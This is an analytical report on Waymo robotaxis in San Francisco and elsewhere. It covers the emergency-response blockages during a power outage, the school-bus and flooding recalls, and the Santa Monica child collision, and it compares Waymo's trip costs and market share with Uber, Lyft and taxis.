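Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., probably in part because cars already on the road still had to find parking or return to a depot. Stanford CIS, a technology-law center, pointed out that robotaxis were also blocking one another. Staff may therefore have needed to free some cars before others could move.

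The fire department's dispatch records show three direct effects on its work:

| Dispatched | Destination | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | The burning substation | A Waymo blocked traffic, and firefighters had to move it so that more units could arrive |
| 5:14 p.m. | Near Natoma and 7th Streets | A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | A fire near Grant Avenue | A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue, and a fire unit could not get past |

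The city logged 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a city transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The true number is probably higher, because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had failed before, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

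Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. The city accepts that it can't cleanly separate Waymo's effect from the outage's, and says most of the extra 911 calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars. The outage is a fair explanation for the traffic in general, but not for an ambulance stuck behind a Waymo.

Waymo updated its whole fleet to give cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also said it had improved staffing for major incidents and given its hotline staff more training. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo said it could add staff as demand rose.

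Only another outage of that size can show whether the changes work. An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage roads and cut the communications that remote assistance needs.

### Blocked fire engines and emergency scenes

Robotaxis were getting in firefighters' way before the power cut. Mission Local (2023) counted about 55 fire department reports of driverless cars entering fire and emergency scenes, most from between May and early August 2023. In June, the department changed the name of these reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The total includes Cruise cars as well as Waymo's, since Cruise was still operating then.

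According to the California Assembly paper, the county transportation authority had described unplanned stops earlier that year that lasted from minutes to hours. They were concentrated downtown and on streets with transit or bike routes. The authority thought most went unreported because they happened late at night or people didn't think to call 911.

When a Waymo is in their way, firefighters have no driver to tell to move, so they first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to Waymo's staff through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they can release control to a firefighter to drive it away. Each step takes someone away from the emergency. Patrick Rabbitt, a fire department deputy chief, told the March hearing that firefighters couldn't always reach the company by phone. A day earlier, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to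 a mass shooting in Austin.

### School buses

The school-bus fault began with a software update dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo programs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, when a car was waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

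According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district reported 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's November 5 letter about the fix. Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software. But the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

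At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that four vehicles had passed the bus before the Waymo moved and another followed it. The recall corrected a fault in the software's priorities, so it could not have prevented the agent's wrong answer.

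NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 to find out whether the recall fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

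The fix may have greatly reduced violations even if most of them came after it. The fault was on the road for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, and schools were open for roughly 35 weeks between then and the new inquiry. If NHTSA counted that whole period, the weekly rate of violations could have fallen by three-quarters and slightly more than half would still have come after the fix. But a fix that leaves a quarter of the violations is incomplete. Waymo's reply doesn't settle the question, because police don't cite every violation.

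Waymo said in December 2025 that the software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the filing includes no rates for human drivers or Waymo's cars. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents.

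### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The fault was in the car's decision to continue after detecting the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the fleet may have had the fault for four years before a car encountered the conditions that revealed it.

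Waymo responded the same day with weather limits and map changes that kept its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions depend on predicting where water will collect. A month later, Waymo cars in Atlanta ran into floodwater during flash flooding. One had to be recovered, and Waymo paused its service there, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It is unclear whether those cars were on the faster roads that the recall concerned. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix.

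Waymo took the same precaution more broadly when it suspended Bay Area rides during the November 18 storm. This kept its cars out of the water but left passengers without a Waymo when the streets were hardest to travel.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

The January 23, 2026 collision appears in crash data as one minor injury, but that count can't show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

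A 9-year-old girl got out of a car near her elementary school during morning drop-off and hurried across the street. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but still hit her. She walked to the curb and did not need an ambulance. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026).

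Waymo said the student came from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's preliminary account, based on video, describes the SUV as one of five vehicles lined up at a stop sign (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). A careful driver might expect a child to step out of a line of cars beside a school.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. So a car that had kept to 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her.

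The Waymo was driving well under the speed limit, and many human drivers would have been going faster, so that calculation doesn't prove the car was careless. But the calculation explains why NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car used appropriate caution given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's alert-driver test can't answer this, because it takes the car's speed as given. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026, and both it and NHTSA were still investigating in June.

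### Measuring failures without crashes

The simplest measure, failures per million miles, doesn't show how many cars fail at once. The 1,593 stops during the power cut equal about 1% of the remote assistance stops Waymo reported in California for the third quarter of 2026, so they would barely change a quarterly rate.

A better denominator is the number of times a car faces the situation, such as a dark signal, a stopped school bus or a closed lane. Time matters too, since a two-minute stop and an hour-long one count the same in a simple tally. The figures from the power cut show how far outsiders can get:

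| Measure | Power-cut figure | What outsiders still need |
|---|---|---|
| Long stops per dark signal crossed | About 1 for every 4.4 | How many stops were at dark signals |
| Time cars stood still | At least 53 hours | The length and place of each stop |
| Average hotline call | 5 minutes | The wait before staff answered |
| Fire department responses affected | 3 | Delays that nobody recorded |

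The 53 hours is a minimum because it counts each of the 1,593 stops as exactly two minutes. Waymo filed detailed data with the CPUC but claimed confidentiality, so even the city can't see where the stops were or how long they lasted. The transport agency has asked the commission to reject such claims. Federal crash reports and recall filings are public, but neither gives a regular count of blocked roads.

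The DMV's new rules will cover only some of these failures. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars were stuck together. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. About 96% of the power-cut stops would not count, however long they lasted.

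Human drivers also double-park, stall and block ambulances, but the city's records were not designed to produce a comparable rate for them. School buses offer the best chance of a fair comparison because their stop-arm cameras record both human drivers and robotaxis. A school district could compare how often each illegally passes a stopped bus if it also counted how often each encountered one.

### Closing areas and reporting violations

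Under the state's new rules, local emergency officials can order driverless cars to stay out of an area. Within two minutes of receiving the order, companies must direct cars already inside to leave, according to the California DMV. A company that ignores an order can lose part or all of its permit.

San Francisco already had a weaker version of this. During the Grant Avenue fire, officials sent companies "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., yet at 5:43 a dispatcher was calling about a Waymo blocking the street, and at 5:53 the dispatcher was still on hold. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to instruct its cars to leave. That would help with cars that can still drive, but an instruction alone can't move a car that is waiting for a remote assistant. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to linking the city's messages directly to its software.

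The city also wants the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in joint exercises with local agencies.

Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law (California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026)). The notice goes to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must correct, a spokesman told the Miami Herald.

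The notice a robotaxi company receives carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their license. That makes some sense for a fleet, where correcting the software matters more than a fine of a few hundred dollars. A bigger weakness is that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency relies on the company to report its own violations. It is unclear how often officials have closed an area or issued a notice since the rules took effect.

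## Travel time, price and availability compared with ride-hailing and taxis

In the latest Bay Area price comparison, a Waymo cost $2.22 more than an Uber on average and took about two and a half minutes longer to arrive. Whether that makes it worse value depends on tips, how much the passenger's time is worth, and things a price comparison doesn't measure, such as whether a driver will accept a guide dog.

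### The cost of a trip

A passenger's cost combines money and time:

trip cost = fare + tip + value of time × (waiting time + riding time)

- **Fare:** everything the passenger pays the company, including fees and surge pricing, the extra charge at busy times.
- **Tip:** what the passenger adds for the driver. In a Waymo it is zero.
- **Waiting time:** the time from the request until the passenger is in the car, including any walk to the pickup point.
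- **Riding time:** the rest of the trip, including any walk from the drop-off point.
- **Value of time:** what the passenger would pay to save an hour. It might be $100 for someone late for a flight and $10 for someone with a free evening.

If one service is cheaper and the other is faster, they cost the same at one particular value of time:

break-even value of time = difference in fare and tip ÷ difference in hours

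A passenger whose time is worth more than that should take the faster service.

### Fares and waits in the Bay Area

The best local figures come from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. Its latest study covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay (Axios, *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*, 2026) from November 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026 (Obi, 2026). Obi simulated ride requests and recorded what each app offered (Molla, *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*), so the fares exclude tips. The table also includes average fares from Obi's first study, in spring 2025.

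| Service | Average fare, spring 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Median fare, winter | Average wait, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $17.25 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $14.94 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $12.99 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla, with a human at the wheel | not included | $8.17 | $7.39 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft in the first study, which covered nearly 90,000 rides, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. By winter, the gaps had narrowed to 13% with Uber and 27% with Lyft.

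Most of that change came from Uber, whose average fare rose by $1.89 while Waymo's fell by 74 cents. The winter study ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when holiday demand may have pushed up Uber and Lyft fares, so part of the narrowing could be seasonal. Waymo's average wait grew from 4.3 minutes in April to 5.7 minutes.

Molla reports that Waymo's price premium had almost disappeared on longer rides, so short rides must account for most of the average premium.

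Fares have probably changed since then. Nationally, the average price of an Uber trip rose 8.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $24.62, and Lyft's rose 6.2%, to $19.83, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026). Part of the increase comes from riders choosing more expensive types of car, so the price of a basic ride rose by less.

A single quote can also be far from the average. Consumer Reports found in June 2026 that Uber and Lyft charge widely different fares for nearly identical rides, according to CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* (2026).

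Waymo has added two offers since Obi's winter figures. One is a $30 monthly membership, which Miller (2026), in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, considers poor value compared with competitors' offers. Someone who takes ten rides a month would have to save more than $3 per ride to come out ahead. The other is a discount for Bay Area riders who also use public transit and link their Visa card in the app. Rudick (2026), in *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program*, reports that transit advocates see some benefit for regional rail but don't consider the program a substitute for good bus service.

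San Francisco sets metered taxi fares at $4.15 for the first fifth of a mile, then 65 cents for each further fifth and 65 cents for each minute of waiting or traffic delay (SFMTA's *Taxi Fares*). When these rates took effect in November 2022, the city's transport agency estimated the average ride at $18.98 including a 15% tip (SFMTA's *Taximeter Rate Increase*), or about $16.50 without it. Metered fares do not rise with demand. Passengers who book through the Flywheel, Curb or Arro apps can instead accept a fixed price in advance, an option the city made permanent in May 2025 (CBS News' *San Francisco makes upfront taxi pricing program permanent* (2025)).

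### A trip within San Francisco

In Obi's data, Tesla charged an average of $8.17 per ride and $1.99 per kilometer, which implies an average trip of about 2.6 miles. The metered taxi fare for that distance would be $11.95, or $14.55 if the cab spent four minutes stuck in traffic.

The table uses Obi's average fares and waits for the app services. It assumes an eight-minute wait for the taxi, a 13-minute ride in every car and a value of time of $30 an hour.

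| Service | Fare | 15% tip | Wait | Trip cost without tip | Trip cost with tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | none | 5.7 minutes | $29.06 | $29.06 |
| Uber | $17.47 | $2.62 | 3.2 minutes | $25.55 | $28.17 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $2.32 | 5.1 minutes | $24.54 | $26.86 |
| Taxi | $14.55 | $2.18 | 8 minutes | $25.05 | $27.23 |

Before tips, Waymo is the most expensive choice. For a passenger who doesn't tip, Uber is better at any value of time because it costs less and arrives sooner. With a 15% tip, the Uber costs 40 cents more than the Waymo, so the Waymo is better only for passengers who value their time at less than about $9 an hour. With a 20% tip, that threshold rises to about $30 an hour. Lyft is also cheaper before tips and arrives sooner, so Waymo could be better only for passengers who would tip a Lyft driver more than 27%.

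The choice between Uber and Lyft depends more on how much riders value their time. Without tips, Lyft costs $2 less than Uber but takes two minutes longer to arrive, so Uber is better for riders who value their time at more than about $60 an hour. If a supervised Tesla is available, it is a better choice than Lyft for those who value their time at less than about $43 an hour. Axios notes that Tesla is probably subsidizing its fares, as Uber and Lyft did in their early years.

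The weakest assumption is that riding times are equal, because Obi compared prices and waits but not how long the rides took. If a rider's time is valued at $30 an hour, each extra minute in a Waymo would add 50 cents to the cost of the trip.

### Downtown to San Francisco International Airport

A taxi ride from downtown to the airport is about 14 miles and would cost $49 on the meter with no traffic delay. San Francisco adds no fee for dropping a passenger at the airport, but a $6 pickup fee brings the fare in the other direction to $55. In March 2026, the city proposed the same amount as a flat fare from the airport to downtown, based on meter data, in SFMTA's *Taxi Outreach Meeting* (2026). The fare was still a proposal in May, when SFMTA put the results of a driver survey on the agenda.

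Obi has not published fares for this route. The table assumes that Waymo and Uber both charge $40, since Waymo's premium nearly disappears on longer trips. It also assumes 25 minutes by freeway and 45 minutes on surface streets, which Waymo must use under the state's November order. The waits and the $30 value of time are the same as before.

| Service | Fare | 15% tip | Wait plus ride | Trip cost without tip | Trip cost with tip |
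|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo by freeway | $40 | none | 31 minutes | $55.37 | $55.37 |
| Waymo on surface streets | $40 | none | 51 minutes | $65.37 | $65.37 |
| Uber by freeway | $40 | $6.00 | 28 minutes | $54.08 | $60.08 |
| Taxi by freeway | $49 | $7.35 | 33 minutes | $65.50 | $72.85 |

Before the order, Waymo was the better choice for a passenger who tips unless their time was worth more than about $139 an hour, because saving the $6 tip outweighed a slightly longer wait. On surface streets, the trip takes nearly 23 minutes longer than an Uber, so Waymo is better for that passenger only if their time is worth less than about $16 an hour. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, Waymo would have to charge about $34.70 instead of $40 to match a tipped Uber.

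Uber is the better choice in either case for someone who doesn't tip. Without freeway access, a Waymo's fare is $9 lower than an untipped taxi's, but the extra travel time roughly offsets the saving.

A drop-off at the airport's rental car center could add more time. If the train from there to the terminal takes ten minutes, the extra time adds another $5 to the cost of the trip, using the same value of time.

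Taxis charge 150% of the meter for destinations more than 15 miles beyond the city or the airport, which makes long trips down the Peninsula much more expensive. A taxi from the airport to Palo Alto costs $81 to $88 at the ordinary rate and about $122 where the higher rate applies, according to the city's March slides.

### What the safety gain is worth

The dollar value of Waymo's lower injury rate can be estimated by multiplying the crashes a ride avoids by the cost of a crash. The US Department of Transportation has valued an average injury crash at roughly $300,000 in its guidance for cost-benefit studies. The table shows the result for a five-mile trip on surface streets, using Waymo's Bay Area rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and three estimates of the rate for human drivers. The last column includes Waymo's empty miles but no empty miles for the human driver.

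| Source of the human rate | Human injury crashes per million miles | Value of the safety gain | Value with Waymo's empty miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark for all drivers | 6.71 | $9.06 | $8.14 |
| Uber's 2020 reports | 3.73 | $4.59 | $3.67 |
| IIHS data, adjusted for underreporting | 1.87 | $1.80 | $0.88 |

The safety gain is worth about twice the $2.22 gap in average fares if it is calculated from Uber's reports, but less than the gap if it is calculated from the IIHS rate. Uber's reports are flawed, but they are the closest match to the choice a passenger faces. At the rate in Uber's reports, the safety gain equals the fare gap if an injury crash costs about $145,000, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the federal cost figure.

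These values are too high for a passenger thinking only of themselves because they include harm to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. They are also too high because the human rates include crashes that were never reported to police, which are probably milder than the average crash behind the federal figure.

Airbag deployments in the passenger's own car (0.06 per million miles for Waymo, 1.13 for human drivers) are a better guide to personal risk. If each of those crashes also cost $300,000, the safety benefit on a five-mile trip would be worth about $1.60, somewhat less than the fare gap with Uber. A passenger who considers only the people inside the car therefore has less reason to pay extra for a Waymo than a city has to want them to.

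For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the safety gain from taking a Waymo to the airport on surface streets does not justify the slower trip. Human drivers have an estimated 0.8 to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles on the freeway. Waymo's lower rate on surface streets would be worth between about 55 cents and $9.40 over 14 miles, which is less than the $10 of time lost in the extra 20 minutes.

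Deaths are left out of this calculation, because Waymo's record doesn't yet show an advantage over Uber on them.

### Where and when each service runs

As of mid-November, Waymo did not take riders to Oakland, but Uber, Lyft and taxis cross the bay. Waymo runs at all hours, though a storm can suspend its service while human drivers can still work.

The pickup point matters most to people with luggage or limited mobility. Waymo directs riders to a legal stopping place and waits five minutes there, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an investment research report. Uber and taxi drivers often stop illegally in front of the door, which is convenient for the passenger but inconveniences everyone behind. For a rider who values time at $30 an hour, a two-minute walk to a Waymo takes $1 worth of time, but someone who can't walk that far may be unable to take the trip.

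Since August 26, 2025, Waymo's cars have been allowed on the part of Market Street closed to private cars, as have a limited number of commercial black cars booked through Uber and Lyft, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*. An ordinary Uber has to stop on a nearby street.

Human drivers can also cancel after accepting a ride, miss the pickup or take a wrong turn. Sacra lists avoiding these problems among Waymo's main attractions. After a cancellation, the passenger has to wait for another driver, so some passengers wait longer than Uber's average suggests. Obi's simulated requests would not capture this extra wait.

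### Passengers with disabilities

An I-PACE has no ramp, so a passenger who can't leave a wheelchair can't ride in one. Taxi and ride-hailing services both offer vehicles with ramps, though the wait for one may still be long. At SFO, passengers can ask the taxi coordinator for a wheelchair-accessible cab or phone for one from inside the terminal, according to the airport. California charges ride-hailing companies a fee to fund accessible service and lets them deduct what they spend on it. Uber requested this deduction for the second quarter of 2026 in its *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026).

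Some drivers refuse to take blind passengers' guide dogs, even though federal law requires them to. In 2021 an arbitrator ordered Uber to pay $1.1 million to Lisa Irving, a blind San Francisco woman who had trouble with drivers over her guide dog on 14 occasions. The US Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that its drivers routinely refuse people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs.

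A Waymo has no driver who could refuse a guide dog, which helps explain why groups for blind people supported the company's expansion. But blind passengers still have to find the car without a driver to guide them to it. They can sound its horn from the app, though this helps less on a street with several Waymos.

A Waymo also has no driver to lift a suitcase, fold a walker or offer an arm to lean on. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers can help, though Uber and Lyft drivers are not obliged to do much of this.

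### Privacy and comfort

Many passengers like having a car to themselves. They can talk freely, choose the temperature and avoid conversation with a driver, and there is no driver who could assault them. But the car has cameras, and data privacy ranked third among people's worries about robotaxis in Obi's second survey, after safety and technology failures.

In that survey of 2,002 people in states with at least one robotaxi service, 63% were comfortable with driverless cars, up from 35% in spring 2025. Nearly half said robotaxis could become their main way of hailing a ride, up from 24%. More men than women would trust one for collecting a child (57% vs. 47%) or getting to a hospital in an emergency (62% vs. 56%).

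The two surveys may not be directly comparable, because the first had just over 500 respondents and Obi may have recruited them differently. Neither was limited to the Bay Area, where people see the cars every day.

### Waymo's share of the San Francisco market

The rides people pay for are usually better evidence of what they prefer than their survey answers. Several data companies estimate Waymo's share of San Francisco ride-hailing from samples of customers' email receipts or card payments.

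| Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 0% | 66% | 34% | Email receipts, trips inside Waymo's area |
| End of 2024 | about 22% | 55% | 22% | Email receipts, trips inside Waymo's area |
| Early January 2025 | just over 14% | under 55% | 31% | Card spending in San Francisco |
| April 2025 | 27% | not given | not given | Email receipts, trips inside Waymo's area |
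| June 2026 | 15% | not given | not given | Total bookings, different area |

Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025) gives the 2023 and 2024 splits, and Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) gives the card figures. The investment firm BOND published the 27% estimate, using data from the data company YipitData. According to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025), that estimate put Waymo ahead of Lyft. The June 2026 figure also comes from YipitData, as cited in Darth Sahara's Russian-language news report *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026).

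The April 2025 and June 2026 estimates of Waymo's share measure different things, which could explain why the share appears to have nearly halved. The earlier estimate counts only trips that start and end inside Waymo's operating area, which excludes airport rides because Waymo didn't offer them. Darth Sahara warns that the area covered by the estimate changed as the service grew. If Waymo still had 27% of bookings in its old area and none elsewhere, its share of a market 1.8 times as large would be 15%. The growth in its California rides over the past year also makes a collapse in demand unlikely.

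All these estimates are shares of spending. At Obi's winter fares, a Waymo ride costs about 17% more than a typical mix of Uber and Lyft rides, so 15% of spending would be about 13% of rides.

### What market share shows about preferences

Thousands of people a day pay more and wait longer for a Waymo, so they must value something besides price and waiting time. In Obi's first survey, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft, and 43% of all respondents said they would pay extra, up to $10. The 70% doesn't mean most passengers would choose Waymo, because people who liked the idea of a driverless car were the most likely to try one.

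Waymo's market share is hard to interpret because its supply of cars is limited. When all its cars are busy, Waymo can raise fares, make riders wait longer or turn them away. Each of these reduces its share, even if people like the service just as much. With a larger fleet, Waymo could gain market share at the same fares.

Novelty has the opposite effect, since visitors and curious residents may ride once and never return. Repeat use suggests that novelty is not the main explanation. More than 33% of Waymo's customers were still buying rides 13 quarters after their first, a higher share than for Uber or Lyft, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo retention leads Uber, Lyft as it expands coverage area*. But that figure covers only Waymo's earliest customers, who were probably its most enthusiastic.

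Newer app data are mixed. Apptopia's *Waymo's robotaxi lead is shrinking* reports that the share of younger users who stopped using the app fell from nearly all in early 2026 to about 60% by June. Over the same months, Waymo lost ground among riders aged 26 to 45, its core customers, while Zoox roughly doubled its monthly users. Zoox's rides were free, so its growth is weak evidence of what people would pay.

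Subsidies could also distort Waymo's share. Alphabet doesn't publish what a Waymo ride costs to provide, so outsiders can't tell whether the fare covers it. If it doesn't, some of today's customers may leave when fares rise. But Waymo charges more than its rivals, so it isn't gaining share by undercutting them.

Market share also doesn't measure what passengers would have done without Waymo. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) studies this directly by comparing 268 regular Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 Uber riders in the same places who never used it.

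| Average in six months | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters, all rides | 22.8 | 25.3 | up 11.0% |
| Non-adopters, all rides | 12.9 | 11.4 | down about 12% |
| Waymo adopters, Uber rides only | 18.6 | about 16.0 | down 13.8% |

Uber rides fell by almost the same proportion among non-adopters, 13.2%, so there is no sign that Waymo was pulling these customers away from Uber. If the adopters' total had followed the non-adopters' trend, they would have taken about 20 rides in the first half of 2026, about five fewer than they did. Some of the extra rides may have replaced trips in their own cars, by taxi or by bus, and others may be trips they wouldn't otherwise have made.

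This matters for safety as well as Uber's business, because Waymo reduces injury crashes overall only if enough of its rides replace trips in human-driven cars. The panel doesn't track private cars, so it can't show whether this happens. It is also small, and its Waymo users were already unusually heavy Uber riders. They chose to try Waymo, perhaps because they were about to travel more anyway.
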